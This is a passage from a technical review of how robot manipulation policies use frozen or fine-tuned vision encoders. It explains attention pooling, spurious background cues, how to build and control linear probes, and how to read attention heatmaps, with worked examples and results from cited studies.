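$$\text{AFA}(q, F) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\,(F W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) F W_V$$

Here $F$ holds one patch token per row, and the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn the tokens into keys and values, as in ordinary attention. Training on the demonstrations updates $q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ but not the encoder. For vision transformers, AFA uses 12 attention heads of 64 dimensions each, so different groups of features can have different weights.

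Suppose the cup's four patches each score 6 points more than each of the other 192. Since $e^6 \approx 403$, the cup's patches receive about 89% of the weight, and the other patches receive 11% instead of the 98% they would have with plain averaging. Training can favour such weights even if the background never varies, because the weights must add up to one, and any weight on patches that don't help predict the action reduces the weight on patches that do. The rest of the image can still affect the policy. Earlier layers of the encoder have already mixed information between patches, so the cup's own tokens may change with the tablecloth. A new object can also score highly and take weight away from the cup.

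### Testing the pooling methods on frozen encoders

Tsagkas and colleagues compared these three methods with the encoders' usual output, which is the class token for vision transformers and the channel averages for convolutional networks. They used 14 encoders and ten MetaWorld tasks, with 25 demonstrations per task and no variation in the scene's appearance. They trained each policy five times and tested it in the original scene and in scenes with different lighting or one of 30 other table textures.

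In the original scene, AFA made little difference, with average success of 66.4% compared with 63.1% for the usual output. In the altered scenes, AFA gave the highest success rate for 11 of the 14 encoders, and for several, including VC-1 and MAE, it tripled the rate. Encoders trained to fill in or predict hidden patches gained the most. This training supervises individual patch tokens, so they probably carry useful local information.

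The three exceptions were CLIP, R3M and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs. For CLIP and the labelled-photograph model, no pooling method did better than the usual output. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute this to pretraining that optimized only a representation of the whole image, which left the patch tokens less informative. For R3M, TokenLearner did slightly better than AFA. All three encoders were among the weaker ones in the altered scenes.

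Spatial softmax slightly improved success in the original scene, but in the altered scenes it did worse than the usual output for 11 encoders. A strongly patterned tabletop could cause this by activating a channel in the wrong places, as the second object did in the example above. TokenLearner did poorly in both kinds of scene. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest that its averaging step removes spatial information and that its weights become unstable because they depend on the current image. But AFA also sums tokens without keeping their order, and its weights depend on the current image through the keys. The difference between the two methods may have another cause, perhaps softmax, which lowers the other patches' weights when one patch's weight rises.

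AFA also adds trainable weights to the policy, but these alone don't explain its success, because TokenLearner adds them too and did poorly.

Tsagkas and colleagues also tested AFA on two real robots. A small arm, with DINOv3 as its frozen encoder, learned from 60 demonstrations to pick up a blue cardboard box and place it in a tin. The demonstrations contained no other objects, but the altered scenes had up to seven everyday items. Each condition had 20 trials, with half a point for a successful pick and half for a successful placement. The second robot, a larger arm, pushed an object across a surface, and its altered scenes had added objects or different lighting.

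| | Box into tin: original scene | Box into tin: altered scene | Pushing: original scene | Pushing: altered scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual output | 87.5% | 17.5% | 80% | 0% |
| AFA | 85% | 75% | 80% | 100% |

The pushing results come from only 10 trials in the original scene and 16 in the altered scenes, counting both policies, so the exact rates are uncertain. But differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

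AFA receives only the frozen encoder's tokens, so the frozen features already contained everything its policies needed to succeed in an altered scene. Freezing had therefore not made robust behaviour impossible. But the comparison changes both the choice of tokens and the way they are weighted, so it does not show that the class token contained the same information. The class token may have lost some of the detail that the patch tokens kept.

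These experiments also test only reliance on lighting and texture, which were constant during training and so had no correlation with the action. If a bowl always stood 20 cm to the left of the cup, the bowl's patches would predict the reach as well as the cup's patches do, and AFA could learn to give them most of the weight. Better pooling can filter out information that did not help predict the action in training, but it has no way to filter out information that predicted the action through a spurious correlation.

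### What changes when the encoder is trained

Many policies from 2026 train the encoder by default, mainly because this improves performance under familiar conditions. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, freezing a small DINOv2 encoder reduced average success on the LIBERO tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%, no better than the 78.1% reached with an encoder of the same design trained from random weights. A probe predicting the expert's actions from the pooled tokens explained 81% of the variation in those actions with the fine-tuned encoder and 24% with the frozen one.

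This policy already pooled patch tokens with 48 trainable queries per camera view, which the instruction adjusts, so a method much like AFA did not make up for freezing. The task may have been harder than in MetaWorld, since each policy had to learn many tasks, and the encoder was about a quarter of the Base size. Pooling still mattered after fine-tuning, as success fell from 97.0% to 83.2% when the policy received all 256 patch tokens per view instead of the 48 pooled ones. All these tests used conditions like those in training, so they don't directly measure reliance on the background.

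Training makes an encoder more specific to its task. Wang and colleagues trained an encoder and head together on one task, froze the encoder, and trained a new head on a second task with the same kinds of objects in view. On a real robot, an encoder trained for reaching towards a ball gave 0% success at putting the ball in a bucket, while one trained for the bucket task gave 100% with the same type of head. In simulation, success at sorting nuts onto pegs fell from 54% to 35% when the encoder had been trained on a different task. An encoder that only described the scene should have served both tasks equally well, so these encoders had apparently lost, or never learned, information that their first task did not require. Training could remove the background from an embedding in the same way, but it would not remove background features that are spuriously correlated with the action, because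 those features help to predict it.

The cup and bowl example shows this exactly. The frozen encoder there supplied $x_1 = c$ for the cup and $x_2 = 3b$ for the bowl, and the trained policy was $a = 0.1c + 0.9b$. Now let training adjust the encoder too, by treating its two scale factors as weights $s_1$ and $s_2$, which start at 1 and 3:

$$a = w_1 s_1 c + w_2 s_2 b$$

Since $b = c$ in the demonstrations, gradient descent in very small steps changes each $w_i$ at a rate $r s_i$ and each $s_i$ at a rate $r w_i$. The factor $r$ depends on the remaining error and is the same for the cup and the bowl. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ start at zero, the solution is $w_i = s_i(0) \sinh R$ and $s_i = s_i(0) \cosh R$, where $R$ is the sum of $r$ over time. The share of each feature in the action is then

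$$w_i s_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\, s_i(0)^2 \sinh 2R$$

The two shares keep the ratio 1 to 9 throughout training, and the finished policy is again $0.1c + 0.9b$, so unfreezing the encoder makes no difference in this model. Real encoders are nonlinear, and their shares could shift in either direction, but nothing in the demonstrations indicates that the bowl is the wrong cue.

Experiments with VLAs, where training usually updates many more weights than a small policy head has, are consistent with this. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used Xing and colleagues' LIBERO test, in which the model sees one group of tasks only from the left during training and another only from the right. With the views swapped, a VLA trained only to reproduce actions never completed the instructed task,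 and its shortcut degree was 0.73 out of 1.

Their method, DILL, gives training a separate signal about what to ignore. It uses altered copies of robot videos, with a different viewpoint, background, camera or image quality, to train two encoders. For the "task" encoder, a matching pair consists of the same clip with two different alterations. For the "domain" encoder, it consists of two different clips with the same alteration. Both minimise a contrastive loss over a batch of $B$ pairs:

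$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_i^+)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{B}\exp\big(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k^+)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $z_i$ and $z_i^+$ are the embeddings of the two clips in a pair, sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is low if each clip's embedding is much closer to its partner's than to the others in the batch. This trains the task encoder to discard the alterations and the domain encoder to discard everything else. Another term penalizes correlation between the two encoders' embeddings.

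Both encoders then stay fixed during VLA training. The VLA is trained to predict the task embedding of the next few frames, and its action head receives this prediction together with a representation of the present. Training keeps that representation separate from the domain embedding.

| Training of the VLA | Shortcut degree | Success with swapped views |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.73 | 0 |
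| Also predicts ordinary future features | 0.65 | 0 |
| Also predicts the task embedding | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Full method | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The versions in the second and third rows shared the same architecture and altered videos, so exposure to varied scenes was not enough to remove the shortcut. It largely disappeared only when the prediction target left out the viewpoint. On a real robot that had learned to associate target colours with viewpoints, the full method raised success from 30% to 80% when those pairings were swapped, and eliminated the shortcut in the trials.

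DILL depends on knowing in advance which visual changes are irrelevant, and it may discard something useful. On the unaltered LIBERO tasks it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 95% for OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA without this training. OpenVLA-OFT also did better with new backgrounds (94% against 70%), but with new camera positions it succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 68% for DILL. Kim and colleagues note that the same background pattern can be a spurious cue in one setting and part of the task in another.

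Fine-tuned encoders also have trouble with objects that were absent from the demonstrations. In *RoboMP-DINOv2*, Qi and Yang (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2 together with the policy in seven simulated settings, with 100 demonstrations per task. Success was 50.7% with the task's objects in new positions and 41.0% with added clutter. Their own encoder takes masks that outline the relevant objects and adds a learned vector to the patch tokens inside each outline. With this encoder, success was 60.7% with new positions and 59.7% with clutter, so clutter made almost no difference. They marked the objects instead of blanking out the rest of the image because it may contain an obstacle that the arm must avoid. Like DILL, this method supplies information about relevance that ordinary demonstrations lack.

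*La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between adapting an encoder and varying its training images. Its policy uses a pretrained video encoder with LoRA, which trains small additions to a network while the original weights stay fixed. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered cameras, lighting, backgrounds and other conditions, the full policy succeeded 79.5% of the time. Removing LoRA, which left the encoder entirely frozen, lowered success by 4.7 points. Keeping LoRA but removing random alterations to the training images lowered it by 13.0 points. A frozen encoder with varied images therefore did about 8 points better than an adapted encoder with unaltered ones.

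Freezing the encoder thus hurts precise control and, to a lesser extent, robustness, but it is not the main cause of reliance on the background. The pooling method and the variety of the training images affected performance in altered scenes more than freezing did. The evidence on spurious correlations is less direct, because none of these experiments compared frozen and trained versions of the same encoder on demonstrations with a known spurious correlation.

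## How is a linear probe built, and what does its score mean?

In the cup and bowl example, we knew that one number in the embedding gave the cup's position and the other gave the bowl's. The numbers in a real embedding come without labels, so researchers fit linear probes to find out what the embedding contains. Language model researchers use the same method, and much of the debate about its limits comes from their field. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings.

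### Fitting a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a frozen encoder's output contains the position of a cup and the texture of the table. The steps are:

1. Choose a property and decide how to label it. The cup's position is a number, while the table's texture and the camera view are categories. Lighting can be either, for example a brightness level or a choice between two lamps.
2. Collect images with known labels. A simulator supplies the labels exactly. On a real robot, someone has to measure or annotate them.
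3. Run each image through the encoder and store the embedding, leaving the encoder's weights unchanged. If the policy head receives a pooled vector, this is the vector to probe.
4. Divide the images into a training set and a test set, keeping all frames from one trajectory in the same set.
5. Fit the probe on the training set and score its predictions on the test set.

For a numerical property, the usual model is ridge regression:

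$$\min_{w,\,w_0}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(y_i - w\cdot z_i - w_0\big)^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ is its label and $w_0$ is a constant. The penalty $\lambda$ discourages large weights, which could otherwise fit accidental details of the training images. Researchers usually choose $\lambda$ by trying several values on held-back parts of the training set.

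For a property with $K$ categories, the usual model is logistic regression, which gives each category a probability:

$$p(y = k \mid z) = \frac{\exp(w_k\cdot z + w_{0k})}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(w_j\cdot z + w_{0j})}$$

Step 4 matters because neighbouring frames have almost the same embedding. If a dataset has 50 demonstrations of 100 frames each, and the table's texture stays the same throughout each demonstration, the 5,000 frames provide only 50 independent examples of a texture. A linear model with 768 weights can almost always fit any set of labels on 50 points. If some frames from every demonstration are in the training set, the probe can learn each demonstration's label separately and then classify the remaining frames correctly, even if the labels were assigned to demonstrations at random.

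The score for a numerical property is the share of its variation that the probe explains on the test set:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Perfect predictions $\hat{y}_i$ give an $R^2$ of 1, always predicting the test set's average $\bar{y}$ gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative score. $R^2$ also depends on how much the property varies. A typical error of 1 cm gives 0.99 if the cup's positions have a standard deviation of 10 cm, but 0.75 if they have a standard deviation of 2 cm, so reporting the error in centimetres as well is useful. For categories, the score is accuracy, which needs to be compared with chance. An accuracy of 60% is far above chance for ten equally common textures but only slightly above it for two.

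### Probing patches and actions

A probe on the pooled embedding shows whether a property is present, but not which parts of the image it can be read from. To map this, researchers can apply the same probe to every patch token, with a label for each patch, such as the object visible there. The map shows which patch tokens the information can be read from, but the information may have come from elsewhere in the image because the encoder's layers mix the patches.

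*SGMR* (2026) fits linear probes to a frozen policy's query tokens, which are extra vectors that gather information from the image. One probe turns each token's 512 numbers into a 32 by 32 grid of object labels, and another predicts depth. The resulting maps separate a basket from the objects on the table and follow the rough shape of the scene around the moving arm. Maps like these need a baseline because, if the objects hardly move between images, the probe's constant term can reproduce most of the layout without using the token.

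A probe can also predict the expert's action. A linear probe that does this from a single frame is equivalent to a linear policy head trained by behaviour cloning, so it can learn the same spurious correlations. Liang and colleagues instead train a small transformer, which is not a linear probe, to predict the commanded movement between two frames 16 steps apart. They define this movement as the difference between a later command and the robot's current joint state. Because the first frame partly shows the current state, they also train a control that predicts the same target from that frame alone. Only the improvement over this control reflects the change between the two frames.

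In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) use frozen features to compare two ways of training a policy. Their policies receive both images and readings of the robot's own state, such as the gripper's position. On a simulated assembly task, adding these readings lowered the success rate from 83% to 75%. The researchers argue that the readings change more clearly than the image during a movement, so training comes to depend on them and the visual part learns less. Their method, GAP, weakens the training signal to the part that processes the readings whenever the motion is about to change, because the robot must then find its target by sight.

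To check the visual part on its own, they froze it, trained a new head to predict actions from its output, and ran the resulting policy:

| Visual part trained | Assembly | Assembly, new object positions | Threading | Threading, new object positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without GAP | 61% | 45% | 26% | 14% |
| With GAP | 74% | 69% | 41% | 27% |

Lu and colleagues call this linear probing, but the percentages measure how often a running robot policy succeeds, which depends on how errors build up over an episode. With 100 trials per condition, the 13-point difference on assembly is only just larger than chance would readily produce. The 24-point difference with new object positions is much more convincing. The test shows that GAP's visual features support better control, but not which properties of the scene they contain.

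### Comparing the object with the background

Researchers can look for irrelevant content by fitting several probes to the same embeddings, one for the object's position and others for factors such as texture, lighting and camera view. Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back to Parsimonious Latents* that frozen encoders retain textures, lighting and background details that do not affect control. But their linear probes measured the state of the robot, the objects and the goal. Testing the argument would also require probes for those details.

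Scores for different properties are hard to compare directly, since an $R^2$ of 0.9 for position and an accuracy of 90% for texture are on different scales. Comparing scores for the same property at different points in the network is more informative. For example, Tsagkas and colleagues' experiments did not show whether the class token had lost information that the patch tokens kept. Fitting probes for the box's position and the table's texture to both kinds of token could help answer this.

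The images used to fit the probes can themselves contain a spurious correlation. In the cup and bowl example, the embedding is $(c, 3b)$, and $b = c$ in every demonstration. If we fit a cup probe to these images, it has the same inputs and targets as the policy head. With a very small penalty, ridge regression therefore finds the same weights, and the probe predicts

$$\hat{c} = 0.1c + 0.9b$$

On new images with the bowl in its usual place, the prediction is exact and $R^2 = 1$. Now let the cup and bowl vary independently, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The error is $0.9(c - b)$, and its mean square is $0.81 \times 2\sigma^2 = 1.62\sigma^2$, so

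$$R^2 = 1 - 1.62 = -0.62$$

The probe does worse than always guessing the average position, because its output depends mostly on the bowl's position. A probe for the bowl's position, fitted to the same images, would have the same labels and therefore the same weights. When the positions are independent, the bowl probe's error is $0.1(b - c)$, which gives an $R^2$ of 0.98.

| Images used to fit the probes | Cup probe, bowl in usual place | Cup probe, independent positions | Bowl probe, independent positions |
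|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl always in its usual place | 1 | −0.62 | 0.98 |
| Cup and bowl placed independently | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second row shows that the embedding contained both positions all along, so the poor score in the first row came from the probe's training images. The cup probe in the second row does not test the policy, which still follows the bowl.

A little variation in the bowl's position may not be enough to stop the cup probe from relying on the bowl. Suppose distances are scaled so that the cup's position has a standard deviation of 1, and the bowl strays from its usual place with a standard deviation of 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the probe becomes $0.17c + 0.81b$, which scores 0.99 on similar images and −0.35 when the positions are independent. Many researchers first rescale every number in the embedding to have the same spread, which also changes the result even though the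 encoder is the same. On the original images, in which the bowl never strays, rescaling gives $\hat{c} = 0.5c + 0.5b$ and raises the score for independent positions from −0.62 to 0.5.

The most reliable way to keep a probe from predicting one factor just by recognising another is to combine every value of one with every value of the other. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) does this for scenes and instructions. It uses ten simulated scenes, and within each scene the objects and the robot always start in the same places. Each scene contains six objects, and the instruction can name any of them, which gives 60 combinations. Knowing only the scene therefore gives a one-in-six chance of guessing the named object. Linear probes recovered both the scene and the named object with high accuracy from the internal states of fine-tuned policies.

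In demonstrations, the positions of objects and the robot's arm are also correlated. At the moment of grasping, the gripper is at the cup, so a probe can predict the cup's position from the arm's. Images in which the arm's position is unrelated to the cup's remove this shortcut.

### Checking what the probe has learned by itself

A probe is itself a trained model, so a high score may reflect what the probe has memorised. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the internal vectors of ELMo, a language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising the label for each word. They define the probe's selectivity as

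$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. The difference, 26.0 points, is the probe's selectivity. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Because this second probe could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, its high accuracy on parts of speech is weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy on parts of speech.

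Selectivity can also change which layer ranks higher. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have been more accurate because individual words are easier to identify from it.

For images, a comparable control would give each table texture a random label and keep that label across trajectories. The same textures must appear in the training and test sets, or the labels learned in training will not apply to the test images. Giving each trajectory a random label instead does not work if the data is also split by trajectory, because every probe then scores at chance.

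Researchers still disagree about what selectivity measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internals, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. But Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found in *Probing via Prompting* that accuracy on a control task depends on the representation as well as the probe. Their linear probe learned random word labels with 49% accuracy from the language model GPT-2, but only 36% from a copy with random weights. Pretraining had apparently made individual words easier to tell apart, which also helps a probe memorise labels.

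The choice of test can reverse the ranking of methods. Li and colleagues also tested a method that trains a prefix to the model's input instead of a separate probe. It had the lowest selectivity of the three methods they compared. But with the random copy of GPT-2, it also had the lowest accuracy on real parts of speech, 13% compared with 39% for the linear probe, so by this second test it learned the least by itself.

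*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proposes a different baseline, called a control function. It reduces the representation $R$ to something simpler, $c(R)$, such as the identity of a word without its context. Processing can only lose information about a property $T$, so

$$I(T; R) \ge I(T; c(R))$$

The difference between a probe's score on the full representation and its score on a simpler baseline measures the information that the full representation adds. For images, the baseline could be as simple as the picture's average colour.

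*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that the two approaches have very similar errors as estimates of this added information, provided both use cross-entropy, a measure based on the predicted probabilities. In its experiments, however, the rank correlations between the two approaches were only 0.09 to 0.16 across three languages. Correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same approach were about as low, so the choice of measure affects which probe comes out best.

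A probe's score can also reflect surface differences between groups of images. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, examines a similar problem in probes meant to detect whether a language model has seen a test question during training. Such a probe will use anything that separates the seen questions from the unseen ones, including topic or style. Braun therefore subtracts the score of the strongest classifier that uses only surface differences, but this adds the baseline's uncertainty to the result. Accounting for that uncertainty raised the p-value of one apparently significant result from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

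### Probes for success in robot policies

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) include several of these baselines in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*. They collected 1,400 successful and failed trajectories from LIBERO-Goal and fitted ridge probes to features from VLAs and general image encoders. The target was zero for every frame of a failed run. In a successful run of length $T$, it was $0.99^{T-1-t}$ at step $t$, so it rose towards 1 as the robot approached success.

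They divided the data in two ways. In the first, the test trajectories came from tasks that also appeared in the training set. In the second, the test tasks were new. The table gives $R^2$ for the best layer of each model and for the baselines:

| Features | New trajectories, seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, a successor to π0 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
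| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot's own state | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Fraction of the episode completed | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Task identity | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The robot's state, the stage of the episode and the task cannot explain the trained models' scores. A random projection, which has no learned weights, comes much closer to those scores. It reaches 0.39 on unseen tasks, so π0.5's learned features add 0.16. The similar scores for DINOv2 and CLIP also suggest that most of the information is visible in the scene and does not depend on training with robot actions.

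The choice of split mattered even more on another benchmark, RobotWin. With π0.5's visual features, $R^2$ was 0.87 for new trajectories on seen tasks and −0.85 on unseen tasks. The rank correlation on unseen tasks was only 0.11, so the probe could barely put the frames in the right order. Reporting only the seen-task result would have greatly overstated how general the signal was.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 4,605 pairs of frames that shared a task and time step but had clearly different targets. The π0.5 probe scored the correct frame higher in 94% of pairs. Task identity and elapsed time cannot explain this result, but visible progress could, since one robot may already have moved the plate while the other has not reached it.

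When they randomly swapped the correct answers within pairs after training, accuracy fell to 50%. This would happen with any probe, however much it had memorised, because the swapped answers are random. The test therefore doesn't serve the same purpose as Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which the probe trains on random labels.

A further experiment used the probe to choose among 16 possible action sequences proposed by π0.5. On a plate-pushing task, the policy succeeded 27% of the time with its usual choice, 34% with a random choice among the 16, and 44% with the probe's help. However, the selection procedure first tried each sequence in a simulator, and it also took into account the simulator's reward and whether the sequence succeeded immediately. The main comparison doesn't include a version that used these signals without the probe, so the probe's own contribution is uncertain.

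### Why a failed probe does not prove absence

A low score can mean either that the embedding lacks the information or that a linear model cannot extract it. Suppose a box and a card can each be striped or dotted. Let $u$ be 1 for a striped box and −1 for a dotted one, and let $v$ describe the card in the same way. The product $uv$ is 1 if the patterns match and −1 if they do not. If all four combinations are equally common, $uv$ has no correlation with $u$ or $v$. A linear probe that predicts $uv$ from the embedding $(u, v)$ can do no better than predict the average, so $R^2 = 0$. The embedding still contains both patterns perfectly, so a small nonlinear network can compute whether they match.

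This may help to explain a result in *MomentMem* (2026), which describes a robot policy that stores images of important moments. In one task, the robot must choose the one of three boxes whose texture matches a card it saw earlier. When the experimenters changed the texture on the stored card, the robot never switched to the box with the new texture. They fitted a separate linear probe to each image region to predict which of eight textures it showed, and another to predict the matching box from all four regions together. The matching probe was right 40.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. This low accuracy suggests that the policy's features do not encode the answer in a simple form, but a linear probe could fail to predict the matching box even if every texture were perfectly readable from the features.

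A linear probe can also fail for more ordinary reasons. An object's angle jumps from 359° to 0° after a tiny rotation, so a probe for the angle can fail where probes for its sine and cosine succeed. There may be too few training images, or the penalty may be too strong. The information may also be available at an earlier layer or in the patch tokens but not in the pooled vector. As Braun notes, a negative result shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point in the network.

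A nonlinear probe is a useful second test. If it does much better than the linear probe on new trajectories, the encoder's features probably contain the information in a more complicated form, and a policy head with several layers might be able to use it. Nonlinear probes need stricter controls because they can memorise more.

### High probe scores and failed plans

A system can also have an excellent probe score and still fail at its task. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced LeWorldModel, a system that learns to predict how an action will change an image's embedding. It plans by searching for actions that should bring the embedding close to that of a goal image. In the test environment, a dot moves between two rooms through a door. The encoder is trained together with the rest of the system, but the probe works as it would on a frozen encoder.

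Singh took 4,000 images held out from training, fitted a ridge probe to 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The probe recovered the dot's position with an $R^2$ of 0.9977, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5% of the positions' standard deviation. A nonlinear probe scored 0.9994, so the linear probe missed little of the information.

This first version of the system nevertheless predicted the next embedding poorly, partly because its predictor received only one of every five actions. After Singh corrected this and three other details of the data processing, the prediction error fell by a factor of 36. The position probe's score was 0.9971, almost the same as before.

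The corrected system reached 94% of goals taken from 25 frames later in a recorded episode, but only 26% of goals taken from 100 frames later, even with three times as many steps. LeWorldModel's released weights reached 84% and 14% under the same two conditions, and 8% when the goal was the target recorded for each episode. Probing the dot's position cannot reveal these differences because the encoder's weights are the same in each case.

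The probe's score also depended on how it was fitted. Singh's training logs contained probe scores from 0.93 to 0.997, which made one version of the encoder look clearly worse than the other. Those probes had used far fewer images, so the ridge penalty had a stronger effect. With the same 4,000 images and procedure, the two versions' scores differed by only 0.0006.

Singh had also tested three early versions in a simplified copy of the environment that, to a person, looked almost identical to the original. Planning in the copy was worse than choosing actions at random. The position probe still scored 0.99, but its test images came from the original environment, so the score did not apply to the copy. The copy's embeddings were about 25 times as far from the nearest training embedding as the training embeddings were from each other. Similarly, a probe tested on images of a familiar table cannot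 show whether the cup's position is still readable on a new one.

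## What does an attention heatmap show, and whose attention is it?

Linear probes do not show which parts of the image a network used, so researchers often use attention heatmaps for that. Interpreting a heatmap requires knowing which part of the system computed the attention weights and what happened to them afterwards. Without that information, we cannot safely conclude that a policy is working as intended because the map is bright over the cup, or that it relies on the background because the map is bright over the tablecloth.

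### From attention weights to a picture

The usual heatmap shows the class token's attention in the encoder's last layer. Each attention head $h$ gives patch $j$ a weight $\alpha^{(h)}_{\text{class},j}$. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, follow the common practice of averaging these weights over all $H$ heads:

$$A_j = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha^{(h)}_{\text{class},j}$$

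For the 14 by 14 grid of patches in the earlier example, this gives 196 numbers. The researcher enlarges the grid to the size of the image and lays it over the image as colours. For encoders without a class token, Baxevanakis and colleagues average the attention each token receives from all the others.

Every step in making a heatmap affects how it looks. If one head out of twelve puts 60% of its weight on the cup and the others put none there, averaging the heads leaves only 5% on the cup. Enlarging the grid usually smooths it, which makes the map look more detailed than the 196 values it comes from. Some researchers get sharper maps by giving the encoder a larger image, for example 800 pixels on a side, but a policy that receives 224-pixel images never computes those weights.

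The colour scale can also hide differences in attention. Suppose one patch of bare wall gets 30% of the attention weight and the other 195 patches share the rest, about 0.36% each. A cup patch with three times that share gets 1.1%. If the scale runs from zero to the highest weight, the cup patch appears at less than 4% of full brightness and looks as dark as the patches around it.

### Four maps that look alike

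Papers on robot policies print at least four kinds of map in the same colours:

| Map | What it shows | Same for every policy on one frozen encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder attention | Weights from the class token to the patches | Yes |
| Pooling attention | Weights from a trained query to the patch tokens | No |
| VLA attention | Weights from instruction words or action tokens to the image tokens | No |
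| Gradient saliency | How much a small change in each patch would change the action | No |

A frozen encoder's own attention map cannot explain why two policies that share the encoder behave differently, and it may not describe a computation that either policy uses. In the last layer, the class token's attention affects only the class token. If the policy head receives the patch tokens but not the class token, as in several of the systems described earlier, the usual heatmap shows attention weights that have no effect on the policy.

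A trained pooling layer, such as AFA with its learned query, produces an attention map shaped by policy training. The map shows how much weight the layer gives each patch token, but not how the policy head uses the pooled result.

In a VLA, the image tokens enter a language model along with the instruction, and the action tokens attend to both. Researchers must choose which token's attention to draw, and from which layers. *DTP* (2026) draws a map for each action token by combining the maps from all layers, with more weight on layers that give more of their attention to the image. Other papers map the attention of a word in the instruction, such as the name of an object. That map is less directly related to the action, because the action tokens may make little use of the information the word's token has gathered.

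Gradient saliency starts from the output. It measures how fast the action $a$ changes as the pixels or features $x_j$ of a patch change:

$$S_j = \left\|\frac{\partial a}{\partial x_j}\right\|$$

For the policy $a = 0.1c + 0.9b$ from the cup and bowl example, the sensitivity is 0.1 to the cup's position and 0.9 to the bowl's. A policy with the same encoder that used only the cup would have sensitivities of 1 and 0, so this kind of map can distinguish the two policies. But gradients describe only the effects of very small changes. If a gripper closes whenever an internal score exceeds a threshold, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, even though replacing an object could push the score across the threshold.

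*Look Before Acting* (2026) uses both approaches on VLAs. It maps attention from the action tokens and applies Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by the gradients of the output. It adds a sensitivity test on the grounds that attention maps do not measure how much the predicted action depends on a region.

### Bright patches in an empty background

The original DINO encoder's heatmaps traced the outlines of objects, which helped make such maps popular. However, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that the maps of DINO's successor, DINOv2, and of several other encoders contain isolated bright patches, often in plain areas of background.

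"Vision Transformers Need Registers" traced these patches in the largest DINOv2 model to tokens with an unusually large norm (the length of the token's vector). Most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but about 2% were above 150. The large norms appeared around layer 15 of 40, mostly at patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

Darcet and colleagues then used linear probes to find out what the high-norm tokens contained. A probe could identify an ordinary token's place in the image 42% of the time, but a high-norm token's place only 23%. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but much better for classifying the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, a probe reached 79% accuracy from one randomly chosen high-norm token and 17% from an ordinary one. The researchers concluded that large, well-trained encoders reuse the tokens of uninformative patches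 to store information about the whole image.

A bright patch on a bare tabletop may therefore say little about the tabletop. Its token could even contain information about the cup.

Darcet and colleagues addressed this by adding extra tokens, called registers, to the input. Registers correspond to no patch, and the encoder discards them at the end. In all three types of encoder they trained with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. A single register was enough to remove the visible artefacts from DINOv2's maps. ImageNet accuracy barely changed, but with DINOv2, an object-finding method that depends on clean features improved from 35% to 55% on one benchmark. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, registers made the same method slightly worse.

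An encoder can gain a register without being retrained. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP seemed to produce the large norms. By copying these neurons' highest activation to a chosen patch and setting it to zero elsewhere, they could move the bright spots anywhere in the image, or into an extra, untrained token outside it. Moving them into the extra token cleaned up the maps and left OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy the same, whereas setting the neurons to zero everywhere reduced accuracy by about 20%. Accuracy therefore depends on these activations being present somewhere, but much less on their location.

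Baxevanakis and colleagues tested how far the 2023 findings extend to other encoders. They defined high-norm tokens as the top 2% in each model and repeated the probing experiments:

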